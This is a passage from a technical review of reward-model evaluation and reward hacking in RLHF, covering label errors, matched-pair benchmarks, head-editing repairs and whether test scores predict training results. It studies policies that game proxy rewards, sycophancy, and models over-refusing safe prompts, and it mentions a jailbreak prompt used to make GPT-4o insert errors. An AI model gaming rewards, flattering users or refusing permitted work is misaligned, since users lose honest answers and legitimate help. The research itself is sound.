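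The auditors then used DPO to train three older models with little prior safety training, once on the helpfulness half and once on the full dataset. They measured refusals on XSTest, a set of unsafe prompts and safe ones that resemble them.

| Model | Training data | Refuses safe prompts | Refuses unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 large | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| GPT-2 large | Full dataset | 33.7% | 61.2% |
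| Pythia 2.8B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.4% |
| Pythia 2.8B | Full dataset | 16.0% | 44.2% |
| OPT 2.7B | Helpfulness only | 0.1% | 1.0% |
| OPT 2.7B | Full dataset | 26.0% | 62.5% |

GPT-2 trained on the full dataset refused safe prompts unevenly, rejecting 92% of those that mentioned African Americans but only 20% of those that used the word "older". Some of the apparent safety is confusion, because the auditors detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", and the trained models often apologized for not understanding.

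It is debatable whether these failures are reward hacking. A reward model trained only on helpfulness may give a high score to a plan for a bank robbery and still predict its labelers' choices perfectly. In that case the objective is at fault, and better helpfulness labels would not fix it. The test will always find a drop where the two objectives conflict, so the size of the drop is weak evidence of how a proxy trained on both would fail. People supply the labels for both objectives, but the outputs are usually evaluated with a second reward model or a phrase search. Bai and colleagues are an exception, since they had crowdworkers compare their helpful-only and combined policies.

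### The same prompts with a gold model's labels

Researchers can also turn HH into a gold-model benchmark by keeping the prompts and replacing the human labels. In *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter gold model on HH and sampled new labels from its Bradley–Terry probabilities. A 7-billion-parameter proxy trained on these labels reached 69% accuracy.

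They wanted to know whether a proxy's own internal state could warn of overoptimization. Their measure of uncertainty is

U = b√(eᵀM⁻¹e)

where e is the proxy's internal representation of a response, M summarizes the representations of all the training responses, and b is a constant. U is small for responses that resemble the training data and large for unfamiliar ones. With a gold score for every response, the team could check the measure directly, and it tracked the divergence between proxy and gold reward. They also evaluated their final policies with human assistance, which most experiments of this kind omit.

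*Efficient Exploration for LLMs* (2024) uses a similar simulated labeler to study which responses are worth labeling. Its gold model matches 75.5% of the human labels on helpfulness and 74.8% on harmlessness. By the calculation above, a perfect judge would score about the same, but so could a model that had learned some of the workers' mistakes.

The prompts and the gold model's training data are the only human input to this design. As in any gold-model benchmark, a bias that the gold model learned from its labelers counts as true quality.

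### Training on the data and testing for sycophancy

A fourth design keeps the human labels and measures one specific side effect. In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) tested for sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. They trained a reward model on HH, optimized policies against it, and measured how often the policies abandoned correct answers when a user disagreed. The correct answers are known in advance, so this test needs no gold model.

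Their defense has two stages. In the first, a policy called the Hacker learns to score highly on the frozen reward model, while a small network called the Auditor learns to recognize exploitative responses from the reward model's internal activations. The Auditor's genuine examples are preferred responses from the dataset. Its exploitative examples are Hacker responses with a high value of

S = (1 − C) × G

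G is the amount by which the Hacker's response outscores the preferred one, divided by the gap between the preferred and rejected responses. C compares directions in the reward model's internal representation. It is 1 if the Hacker's response differs from the rejected one in the same direction as the preferred response does. If the rejected, preferred and Hacker responses score 1, 2 and 4, then G = 2. With C = 0.9, S is only 0.2, but with C = 0.1, S is 1.8 and the response looks like an exploit. The Hacker also earns reward for fooling the Auditor, so both keep adapting.

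In the second stage, a new policy trains on the proxy reward multiplied by A², where A is the Auditor's estimate of the probability that a response is genuine. (This assumes positive rewards, since shrinking a negative one towards zero would raise it.) Among high-scoring responses in the sycophancy test, genuine ones kept 82% of their reward and exploitative ones 6%. The results for Llama 3.1 8B were:

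| Method | Sycophancy rate | Helpfulness score | GPT-4o prefers it to the initial policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial policy | 34.1% | 44.8 | – |
| PPO | 67.6% | 79.2 | 62.3% |
| PPO with KL penalty | 53.8% | 70.1 | 62.8% |
| PPO, reward model retrained on Hacker responses | 43.1% | 70.4 | 64.8% |
| Adversarial Reward Auditing | 36.4% | 78.6 | 71.8% |

Ordinary PPO nearly doubled the sycophancy rate, and the Auditor removed most of the increase with almost no loss of helpfulness. Two other 7-billion-parameter models gave similar results.

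These results don't establish that the HH labels reward sycophancy. In a separate experiment, Beigi and colleagues trained a Hacker only to cheat on coding tests, and its sycophancy rate still rose from 36.2% to 58.7%. Attributing sycophancy to the labels would require comparing policies trained on HH with policies trained on other preference data.

The defense can also miss hacking when the labels themselves are flawed, as the researchers acknowledge. If the crowdworkers preferred responses that agreed with them, flattery would lie in the preferred direction. C would be close to 1 and S close to 0, so the Auditor would rarely receive flattery as an example of exploitation. The design uses human judgment in the reward model's training labels, an answer key to identify sycophancy, and GPT-4o to determine win rates.

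### How many labels are wrong?

All four designs inherit the workers' mistakes in some form, and several teams have tried to count them. Liu, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Elephant in the Room*, had GPT-4 judge each pair four times without seeing the original label. In the training set, at least three of the four verdicts agreed with the label for 51,714 pairs and contradicted it for 20,938, so GPT-4 reversed the label for 29% of the pairs with a clear verdict.

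In *RLTHF* (2025), a reward model trained on the full set of labels disagreed with 25% of them. Flipping those labels led DPO to produce better policies, which suggests that more of the flips were right than wrong. *RLTHF* then used the flipped labels as ground truth in all its experiments, so the reward model's judgments replaced a quarter of the human ones.

*Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the highest estimate of wrong comparisons in HH. Cleanlab, a program for finding label errors, flagged 39% of 321,600 HH samples, compared with 6% for UltraFeedback, a dataset labeled by language models. But 321,600 is twice the 160,800 training pairs that *Uncertainty-Penalized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports, so the program probably examined each response separately. In that case, a harmful response that beat a worse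 one would look mislabeled even though the comparison was correct. The audit found many such responses, so 39% probably overstates the share of wrong comparisons.

An error rate of 25% to 29% is therefore plausible, although GPT-4 and the reward model have their own biases. Gold-model benchmarks often use a similar rate, flipping 25% of labels at random, but real errors are unlikely to be random. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators in two RLHF datasets were inconsistent in systematic, directional ways. Removing the least consistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts.

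Existing label errors also affect how to interpret experiments that add more. *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences* (2026) tests training methods on HH with 0%, 20% and 40% of labels flipped. If a quarter of the labels were already wrong at random, the true error rates would be 25%, 35% and 45%. At 45%, a reward model needs about 25 times as many labels as at 25% to detect the same preference, because the labels are 5 percentage points from chance rather than 25. A method that fails in the 40% condition may have had almost nothing to learn from. In the same paper, three people judged 100 test samples from that condition, and their verdicts were consistent with GPT-5's.

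### Old responses and current models

The HH responses are short and come from models from 2022 or earlier. *Rufus-Air* (2026), a recipe for training an open language model, scored them with a recent reward model. The preferred responses averaged −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41, so the new scores are consistent with the old labels on average. But the developers used only the prompts from HH and took every reward from the newer model.

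HH contains few responses as good as those a current policy writes before any optimization. A reward model trained on HH may therefore make large errors on that policy's responses from the first step of optimization. An experiment that pairs the two, as Beigi and colleagues did, probably shows more hacking than a developer with fresh labels would see. Anthropic, which built the dataset, had already found its reward models less reliable at high scores, so it kept collecting responses from newer policies.

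*PLC-DPO* (2026) trains on both the original HH data and HH-Golden, which keeps the prompts but replaces the preferred responses with higher-quality ones. This replacement creates a different problem, because a reward model can do well on HH-Golden by recognizing which system wrote a response. The original pairs offer this shortcut less often because both responses usually came from similar models.

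The old HH data is still useful for comparing methods on the same human labels and for studying failures that depend on how people labeled it. Refusals are the clearest example, because a policy of any ability can learn to refuse. The size of an effect measured on HH is much less likely to hold for current models.

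## How are test pairs of good and deliberately flawed responses made?

Researchers make matched pairs by adding one known flaw to a good response, so they know which response is worse. In the HH data, by contrast, perhaps a quarter of the labels are wrong, and nobody knows which ones. Matched pairs also take the least compute of any kind of benchmark, since they need neither a policy nor a gold model. Testing a reward model on 1,000 pairs requires computing 2,000 scores.

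The result is called the gold-preference rate, where "gold" means the good response and has nothing to do with a gold reward model:

gold-preference rate = (pairs with r(x, y_good) > r(x, y_flawed)) / (all pairs)

Random scores would rank the good response higher in 50% of pairs, and a rate well below that means the reward model favors the flaw. The rate ignores the size of the gap between the two scores. *RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) gives a reward model's scores for three descriptions of Schrödinger's cat. A correct description scored 4.48, and a copy with "superposition" changed to "entanglement" scored 4.47. This counts as a correct ranking, although under the Bradley–Terry model a lead of 0.01 means only a 50.25% probability of preferring the correct description. A longer version of the wrong description scored 4.66, higher than the correct one.

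### Legal answers with one flaw

RewardHackBench, released in June 2026 together with a repair method called HARVE, contains 1,203 pairs in 13 subcategories.

| Flaw in the worse response | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Cites invented court cases | 89 |
| Adds legal jargon without substance | 99 |
| Adds citations that don't support the point | 96 |
| Leaves out one element of a legal test | 100 |
| Puts the burden of proof on the wrong party | 100 |
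| Bends the reasoning towards the outcome the user wants | 100 |
| Gives a disclaimer instead of an answer | 100 |
| Drops caveats such as "likely" | 100 |
| Answers a similar but different prompt | 134 |
| Follows an altered instruction | 92 |
| States factual errors confidently | 47 |
| Has a subtle flaw that arose naturally | 100 |
| Reads well but ignores the instruction | 46 |

The first eight rows cover the 784 professional-domain pairs. The team drafted them with attorneys, had a language model rewrite them at equal length, and had law students review the results. The other 419 pairs come from LLMBar, an older test of whether judges notice that a response ignored its instructions.

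On average, the flawed professional responses have 1% more words than the good ones. In the pairs with unsupportive citations, the word counts are almost identical, but reward models process tokens, and a legal citation probably breaks into many of them. In the 19 training pairs of this kind, the flawed responses averaged 28 to 43 more tokens than the good ones, depending on the reward model, and no pair matched to within five tokens. A length bias could therefore still affect this subcategory.

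Keeping both answers the same length also makes it harder to change only one thing. In the benchmark's sample pair, a tenant facing eviction asks about defenses and procedural steps. The flawed answer cites an invented Pennsylvania case but also omits most of the procedural advice, including the reminder to file a court response on time. A reward model could choose the good answer because it is more complete, without detecting the invented case.

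The team tested eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. The models' average rates of preferring the gold response ranged from 67.5% to 84.1%, and the lowest rate in a single subcategory was 21%. Most professional subcategories have about 70 test pairs, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about six percentage points. A rate of 21% is clearly worse than chance, but small differences between models within a subcategory could easily be due to chance.

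On the training pairs, missing legal elements and dropped caveats were among the three or four weakest subcategories for all eight models. One 3-billion-parameter model preferred the answer without caveats in all 20 training pairs. People without legal training might also prefer the more confident answer, so the dropped-caveats subcategory measures agreement with experts more than with typical users.

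### Editing the reward head

HARVE is designed to repair these failures without retraining the reward model. It changes only the reward head, a list of weights w used in the model's final linear step, r = w · h, where h is the model's final internal representation of the prompt and response.

For each reward model, the team took its three or four weakest subcategories and kept the training pairs that the model ordered wrongly. The difference h_flawed − h_good, averaged over those pairs, gives one "hacking direction" v per subcategory. If P is the projection onto the space that these directions span, the edit is

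w′ = w − αPw

where α sets the strength. Since v lies in that space, w′ · v = (1 − α)(w · v). At α = 1, the edited model no longer rewards movement along v, and above 1 it penalizes it. The team tried values from 0 to 3.

A two-dimensional example shows that the edit can correct one pair's ranking and make another's wrong. Suppose w = (1, 2) and v = (1, 0), so that α = 1 gives w′ = (0, 2). For a pair with h_flawed − h_good = (0.5, −0.2), the flawed response leads by 0.1 before the edit and trails by 0.4 after it. For another pair, with a difference of (−0.5, 0.1), the good response leads by 0.3 before the edit and trails by 0.2 after it, because the edit removed useful information carried by v.

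HARVE raised the gold-preference rate on the targeted subcategories by an average of 21.1 points (range 10.5 to 32.3). That was 13.7 points more than the better of two fine-tuned versions of each model. Those versions were trained for fewer than 200 steps at a low learning rate, so they are a weak comparison. The directions are also based on little data, with an average of nine wrongly ordered pairs per direction and only three in four cases.

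On RM-Bench, the average gain across eight models was 2.4 points. RM-Mistral-7B gained 20.65 points, which alone adds 2.6 points to the average, so the other seven together seem to have stayed level or lost slightly. The team also consulted RM-Bench when choosing α, so it isn't a fully independent test. The 21.1-point and 2.4-point figures are both based on wins on fixed pairs, not on a trained policy's performance, and the team did not use the edited models for RLHF or best-of-n.

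The team also asked whether the hacking directions merely capture style. They estimated a style direction by contrasting the longest and shortest quarters of a set of good responses. Removing only this direction lowered the rate on targeted subcategories by 0.8 points, removing everything else in the hacking directions raised it by 5.3, and removing the whole directions raised it by 16.7. They conclude that the two parts interact. But the reward head is linear, so for the average wrongly ordered pair, the two partial edits change the score gap by amounts that add up exactly to the change from the full edit. The full edit may have raised the rate more only because it moved the gap far enough for more pairs to change order.

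A linear edit probably can't fix every reward-model failure. Fein and colleagues sorted these failures by whether they respond to linear intervention.

### Two other ways to make pairs

PreferenceHack, introduced in *Activation Reward Models for Few-Shot Model Alignment* (2025), tests how well a model learns to avoid a flaw from a few examples. It has six splits, each with 80 examples to learn from and 920 test pairs. Three splits use text, and three apply the same biases to captions of images. GPT-4o-mini wrote the flawed responses. The text splits gave these results:

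| Split | Good response | Flawed response | GPT-4o | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen, steered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Human summary of a Reddit post | Wordy, repetitive summary | 3.9% | 1.4% | 78.4% |
| Format | Preferred response from HH | Rejected response, rewritten as an unhelpful list | 48.0% | 41.6% | 68.3% |
| Positivity | Answer from an instruction dataset | The same answer, made flattering and useless | 92.4% | 88.7% | 96.7% |

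In the GPT-4o column and the first Qwen column, the models judged responses without examples. For the last column, the researchers averaged the activations of selected attention heads over the examples and inserted those averages while the model judged new responses.

In the length split, a person wrote every good summary and GPT-4o-mini wrote every flawed one, so the author changes along with the length. The labels also assume that the human summary is better, though many Reddit summaries are careless and a five-sentence summary may tell the reader more. GPT-4o's results on this split therefore don't establish that it has an overwhelming length bias. The steered model's gain is also ambiguous, because its 80 examples were made the same way as the test pairs, so it could score well by learning to recognize GPT-4o-mini's writing.

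In most RM-Bench pairs, the same model wrote both responses. For mathematics and code, Liu and colleagues sampled several GPT-4o answers to each problem and used answer keys and unit tests to select one correct and one incorrect answer. For chat, they used a jailbreak prompt to make GPT-4o insert factual errors into its own answers, and human annotators checked both versions. The exception is harmful requests, where GPT-4o wrote the refusals and an uncensored Llama model wrote the harmful answers.

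They then produced three versions of every response: concise, detailed in plain text, and detailed with Markdown formatting. Comparing each good version with each flawed one gives nine comparisons per prompt. "Easy" accuracy covers the three in which the good response has the more elaborate style, "normal" the three with matching styles, and "hard" the three in which the flawed response is more elaborate. These are some of the 2024 results:

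| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork Llama 3.1 8B | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 70.1% |
| Nemotron 340B | 81.0% | 71.4% | 56.1% | 69.5% |
| SOLAR 10.7B | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 64.8% |

The Skywork model scored 42 points lower on hard comparisons than on easy ones, although the underlying answers were the same. SOLAR had the opposite bias and did better when the good response was plainer. The separate columns are more informative than an average, which can be the same for a model with no style bias and one whose bias helps in half of the comparisons and hurts in the other half.

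The pairs aren't perfectly matched in length. In chat, the detailed flawed responses average 406 tokens and the good ones 351, so a model that rewards length is at a slight disadvantage even in the normal comparisons.

### Traces of the rewriting model

A language model asked to change one thing in a text usually changes other things too. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) demonstrated this using film reviews, where starting with a vowel should not matter. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel, then asked GPT-4o to change the opening. GPT-4o also corrected the typos, and one review's reward rose from −7.6 to −5.6. Comparing the original with the rewrite would suggest that an opening vowel lowers the reward by two points.

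Their solution is to rewrite the response a second time and compare the two rewrites. When GPT-4o restored the opening vowel, the reward stayed at −5.6, so the comparison gives the correct effect of zero. This works if the side effects of rewriting are equally likely in both directions and add a separate amount to the reward.

The method is harder to apply to deliberate flaws, and its assumptions are less likely to hold. To reverse a flaw, for example, the rewriter would have to restore a missing legal element that it may not know. An instruction to make an answer useless may also have different side effects from an instruction to improve it. RM-Bench's style variants avoid some of these problems because GPT-4o converts the good and the flawed response in the same way.

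The traces a rewriter leaves matter because reward models favor the styles of particular language models, as Fein and colleagues found. If only the flawed response was rewritten, the gold-preference rate partly measures how the reward model scores the rewriter's style. The rate can then be too high or too low, depending on the rewriter.

One way to check for traces is to test whether crude features can identify the flawed response. In *UNMASK*, Ravuru and Srivastava (2026) had a language model propose surface patterns as short programs, then kept those associated with the labels in two separate parts of the data. They found that length, formatting and apologetic refusals predicted which response was labeled as better in sections of RewardBench 2. The test set therefore contains shortcuts, but the researchers did not check whether reward models use them.

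Other teams avoid free rewriting. *DynaCF* (2026) creates training data by altering responses with fixed rules, such as word substitutions. These rules don't add a model's style to the text, but they can change only surface features. *BiasReducer* (2026) uses 1,000 pairs from real votes on a chatbot comparison site, in which people rejected a response that was at least 1.3 times longer than the other and had at least as much formatting.

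However, selecting pairs by their votes concentrates voting errors. Suppose the longer response is really better in 65% of eligible pairs and 20% of votes are mistaken. The shorter response then wins 0.35 × 0.8 + 0.65 × 0.2 = 41% of votes, and 0.13/0.41, or 32%, of those wins are mistakes. A perfect reward model would score only 68% on a test made of pairs the shorter response won.

### Whether the flaw is realistic, and whether it is a flaw

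PreferenceHack instructed GPT-4o-mini to leave out useful information when it wrote flattering answers. A policy in training does not need to do that, because it can flatter the user and still answer the question. The high scores on this split may therefore be weak evidence about subtler flattery. RM-Bench's mathematics and code errors are more realistic, since GPT-4o made them while trying to answer correctly.

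Even when the flaws are realistic, these tests include only one flawed response per prompt, whereas optimization searches through many responses. If a reward model has an 84% chance of ranking the good response above any one flawed response, its chance of ranking it above ten independent flawed responses is 0.84¹⁰, or 17%. Real responses to one prompt are not independent, so the drop would be smaller. This calculation does not show whether the ranking of reward models holds after training.

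The supposed flaw may also be something people want. Bharadwaj and colleagues, who used double rewriting and collected human judgments, found that reward models chose the version with a list 89.5% of the time. These models would score 10.5% on a benchmark that labeled every list as a flaw. But they disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, so people must have preferred the list in roughly three quarters of them. For jargon and vagueness, the models disagreed with people more than half the time, which is much better evidence of a defect in the models.

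A benchmark can contain only the flaws its builders thought of. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (2025) argues that failures vary by reward model, and uses the model's own scores to guide the search for them. The RewardHackBench results support this only in part, because all eight models had trouble with missing legal elements and dropped caveats, but invented cases were among the weakest subcategories for only two.

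*RewardExplainer* (2026) looks for biases without a preset list, then tests each candidate by adding or removing the feature. This covers more biases but brings back the rewriting problem. Two language models graded whether the edits to 50 pairs were minimal, and one of them, GPT-5-mini, had also written the edits.

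## Do scores on a fixed test set predict the result of training?

Biased datasets and matched pairs are both fixed test sets. Several teams have tested whether scores on such sets predict how good a policy will be after optimization. Each team scored a group of reward models, optimized the same policy against each model, and compared the scores with the quality of the resulting policies. Test scores predict best-of-n results fairly well and help identify badly broken reward models, but they are much less useful for choosing among good reward models for reinforcement learning.

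### Similar accuracy, different outcomes

In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model and the same 105,000 or so preference pairs, flipping a different share of the labels for each. Every model then took a turn as the gold model, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 combinations. For each combination, the team computed the share of the achievable gain that the proxy delivered:

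share = (gold reward after optimizing against the proxy − initial gold reward) / (gold reward after optimizing against the gold model − initial gold reward)

The test pairs came from RewardBench, the first widely used test set for reward models, and the policies answered its prompts. The rank correlation between a proxy's accuracy and its share of the gain was 0.75 for best-of-n with 1,280 samples and 0.61 for PPO without a KL penalty. The most accurate proxy often did not produce the best policy. Under PPO, the average of 1/rank for its policy was 0.52, where always ranking first would give 1 and always ranking second would give 0.5.

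These were favorable conditions, because the test and the optimization used the same prompts and the reward models differed only in label noise. The correlation was significantly weaker among reward models trained on different amounts of data than among those that differed only in their base model.

One special case shows what accuracy can reveal. Suppose that a proxy's errors are independent of quality and that both follow normal distributions. If ρ is the correlation between gold and proxy reward, the proxy orders a random pair correctly with probability

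a = 1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

By the regression formula for independent errors, each unit of proxy reward then brings ρ² units of gold reward, so

gold gain per unit of proxy gain = sin²(π(a − 1/2))

An accuracy of 65% gives 0.21, 75% gives 0.50 and 85% gives 0.79. (The paper solves this relation numerically, but it has an exact formula.) Under these assumptions, a developer could predict the result of training from the test-set score alone.

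The trained proxies did not all follow this relation. Gold reward hardly fell at any number of samples when the gold model was the reward model trained on unflipped labels. But when the gold model was one trained with 15% of its labels flipped, gold reward fell noticeably for nearly every proxy, including some about as accurate as proxies in the first group. Independent errors can't cause such a fall, so these proxies' errors must have depended on the response.

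In a separate set of PPO runs, adding a KL penalty made accuracy somewhat better at ranking the whole group of proxies but worse at identifying the best one. The rank correlation rose from 0.48 without a penalty to 0.67 at a strength of 0.05, which Wen and colleagues attribute to the policy staying closer to its starting point. Over the same range, the average of 1/rank for the most accurate proxy fell from 0.52 to 0.40.

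### Which test pairs track optimization

Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, looked for test pairs that better predict the results of optimization. They worked on mathematics, where correctness is an undisputed true reward.

They first needed a single number for how badly optimization goes. They ran best-of-n with up to 1,024 samples and fitted the parabola that Gao and colleagues had found, as a function of d = √KL. If f is the fitted curve for the gold reward and g is the fitted curve for the proxy, then

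γ = ∫₀ᵏ |f(x) − g(x)| dx / ∫₀ᵏ f(x) dx

where k is the largest distance in the experiment, about 2.4. In words, γ is the area between the two curves divided by the area under the gold curve. Both curves appear to show true reward, with f for responses picked by the gold reward itself and g for responses picked by the proxy. A perfect proxy then has γ = 0, and one whose choices bring no improvement has γ = 1, which is almost exactly the value of the weakest reward models in the study.

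Kim and colleagues call γ the degree of overoptimization, but it also counts gains that a proxy never achieves. Suppose f = d(1 − 0.1d). A proxy with g = d(1 − 0.25d) peaks at d = 2 and then declines, and its γ is 0.29. A proxy that achieves half of f at every distance has a higher γ, 0.50, even though it doesn't decline in this range. A low γ therefore means that a proxy captures most of the available improvement, but a high γ doesn't necessarily mean that quality fell.

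The team measured γ for 14 open reward models. Nine score a whole solution, and five are process reward models, which score each step. Two policies, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, generated the solutions to 500 problems. γ correlated closely with best-of-64 accuracy on the same problems, but this correlation is partly built in, because that accuracy is nearly a point on the curve g. The correlation with the results of PPO training is more informative, and γ also accounted for over 70% of the variation between reward models there (r² > 0.7).

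Measuring γ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 scores, so the team looked for a test that needed fewer scores and could predict γ. They compared 16 designs, all built on the same 500 problems. The table shows nine of these designs and gives the r² between each one's test score and γ, measured with the 7-billion-parameter policy and with correctness as the true reward. Under strict scoring, a reward model gets credit for a problem only if it scores every correct solution above every incorrect one. Average scoring gives the share of pairs of correct and incorrect solutions in which the correct one scores higher.

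| Correct solutions | Incorrect solutions | Scoring | r² with γ |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, written by a person | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Single pair | 0.03 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from GPT-4 before RLHF | Single pair | 0.18 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from Gemma 2 27B | Single pair | 0.50 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | One, from a random model | Single pair | 0.82 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Three style variants | Strict | 0.21 |
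| Three style variants | Three style variants | Average | 0.41 |
| One, rewritten by GPT-4o | Nine, from random models | Strict | 0.94 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Average | 0.89 |
| Three, from random models | Three, from random models | Strict | 0.94 |

For mathematics, RewardBench uses the design with an r² of 0.03. The human solutions average 219 tokens and skip steps, while GPT-4's incorrect solutions are wordy, so a reward model can tell them apart without checking the mathematics. A small reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 95.1% on these pairs. After GPT-4o rewrote the human solutions step by step, to an average of 407 tokens, the same model scored 20.2%. Under best-of-64, it produced the lowest accuracy of the 14 reward models, at 26.2%. A process reward model from the Qwen family scored only 66.4% on the original pairs but reached 52.8%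 under best-of-64, the second-highest result.

Style variants, the format RM-Bench uses, also predicted the result of training poorly. Three versions of one solution share the same reasoning, so they cover fewer kinds of mistakes than solutions from different models. Taking all the incorrect solutions from one other model is risky, since r² ranged from 0.50 to 0.75 depending on the model. When the incorrect solutions came from randomly chosen models, drawing a new sample barely changed r².

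With three correct and three wrong solutions per problem, random scores would pass only one problem in 20 under strict scoring, but would get half of the pairs right under average scoring. Strict scoring suits best-of-n, where a single overrated wrong solution can be selected. But the strict three-against-three test had an r² of only 0.74 with accuracy after PPO, while average scoring of the same solutions had 0.83, despite its weaker correlation with γ. Kim and colleagues see this as an example of Goodhart's law, since designing a test purely to match γ may make it a worse predictor of PPO results. They attribute the difference to PPO needing a stable learning signal more than an exactly correct ranking.

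The evidence for this warning is thin, though the warning is sensible. The comparison uses ten reward models, whose PPO policies solved between 26.0% and 30.2% of the 500 problems, each with a standard error of about two percentage points. For the 8-billion-parameter policy, the published scores give an r² of 0.78 for strict scoring and 0.82 for average scoring, so average scoring again has the higher r², but by less than half as much.

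The team also tried three-against-three tests with average scoring on code and safety, using nine reward models and best-of-16. In code, these tests predicted the best-of-16 results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench did. In safety, the rank correlation between test scores and results exceeded 0.6, but r² was not significant. RM-Bench scores had a strong negative correlation with the safety results.

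### From best-of-n to reinforcement learning

Reward models with higher test scores usually do better at best-of-n selection. Liu and colleagues found that higher RM-Bench scores went with larger best-of-n gains in code and mathematics. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in a much larger group of 113 reward models. Each prompt in their test set has one correct response and three incorrect ones, except in one domain, where several responses are correct. Each model picked the best of 16 responses on seven standard tests, and the correlation between the RewardBench 2 score and the average result was 0.87.

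The 16 responses came from Tulu 3 8B SFT, a policy trained only on demonstrations. The team also tried stronger chat models, but those answered so many questions correctly that the choice among 16 responses made less difference. The 0.87 figure therefore applies to a policy with plenty of room to improve.

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that reward models with 70 billion parameters did best at best-of-16, although one with 13 billion had the highest RewardBench score. But in reinforcement learning with PPO, using the paper's improved reward models raised the policies' overall performance surprisingly little.

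Malik and colleagues then ran PPO with 17 reward models, again starting from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 across nine tests. The table shows some of the results. The best-of-16 and PPO columns use different sets of tests, so only scores in the same column can be compared.

| Reward model's base | Preference data | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Skywork and Tulu | 72.9 | 56.4 | 54.5 |
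| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu | 69.4 | 54.7 | 56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork and Tulu | 67.9 | 53.8 | 60.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork | 66.7 | 50.0 | 57.0 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 55.6 | 51.5 | 60.7 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu | 49.8 | 48.0 | 60.2 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Tulu, labels deliberately flipped | 6.1 | 20.8 | 38.0 |

The reward model with the highest test score barely improved the policy, while one that scored 17 points lower produced the best of the 17 policies. The difference lies in how well the reward model matched the policy and its training prompts. Every reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct did poorly, even though that model and Tulu 3 share a Llama base. Reward models trained only on Skywork data, whose prompts differ from those used in PPO, also did worse, but by a smaller margin. The team repeated the mismatched runs with a weaker KL penalty and found the same gap.

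It is unclear why the mismatch does so much damage. Malik and colleagues found that reward models give slightly higher scores to text from their own base model, but they did not show that this causes the damage. Best-of-16 may hide the damage because it only selects among responses from the initial policy, whereas PPO can move the policy towards responses that a mismatched reward model scores inaccurately.

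Twelve of the 17 reward models matched the policy in both respects. Among them, the correlation between test score and PPO result is 0.88, but nearly all of it comes from three poor reward models that the team trained on flipped labels as a control. Without those three, the correlation is −0.26, which can't be distinguished from zero with only nine reward models. The nine had test scores between 49.8 and 68.7, and their policies all finished between 59.5 and 60.7. A researcher could therefore report a strong correlation or none, depending on how many bad reward models they include.

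These results also provide little evidence about late overoptimization. For each reward model, the team reported the best checkpoint across several settings, which leaves out any decline after the peak.

### What voters preferred

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, had people judge policies trained with nine popular reward models, all of which had high RewardBench scores. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct generated 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Each reward model then produced its own training set, in which the response it scored highest was labeled as preferred and a response of random rank as rejected. The team trained the same Llama model on each set with DPO and put the nine resulting policies on Chatbot Arena, where visitors cast 12,190 votes.

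Five of the nine policies rated 11 to 38 points higher than the original model, and the other four rated 2 to 6 points lower. On this scale, a 38-point lead means winning about 55% of comparisons, so all the differences were modest.

The team wanted to know which measurements, taken before training, would have predicted these ratings. They had collected 16,038 earlier votes on responses from 20 chatbots, along with 2,555 prompts with checkable answers and 32 responses to each. The best predictor was simple accuracy on the earlier votes, with a correlation of 0.77. A reward model's ability to rank the 20 chatbots in the same order as the voters had almost no predictive value. The online summary of *Preference Proxy Evaluations*, as the team named the benchmark, includes results on hard prompts that illustrate the difference:

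| Reward model | Agrees with voters on a pair | Rank correlation over 20 chatbots | Rating of trained policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Athene 70B | 66.6% | 0.93 | 1216 |
| InternLM2 7B | 62.1% | 0.76 | 1204 |
| OffsetBias 8B | 59.1% | 0.69 | 1200 |
| Skywork Gemma 27B | 56.6% | 0.95 | 1173 |
| Nemotron 340B | 59.3% | 0.86 | 1172 |
| None (original model) | – | – | 1178 |

The Skywork model often chose the wrong response in individual comparisons, but it ranked the chatbots almost perfectly because those errors average out over thousands of comparisons. In training, both responses in each pair come from the same model, so a reward model that mainly recognizes which chatbot is stronger is little help.

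The correlation of 0.77 is uncertain because it is based on nine reward models, and its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.2 to 0.95. The earlier votes and the final ratings also come from the same website, so voters' preference for certain styles could affect both and raise the correlation. A baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which presumably prefers the longer response, agreed with voters on 59.8% of hard prompts, more often than three of the nine reward models. When Frick and colleagues adjusted the final ratings for style, accuracy on the votes became slightly less predictive of them. Accuracy on the checkable answers, which had been a weaker predictor, predicted the adjusted ratings as well as it had the original ones.

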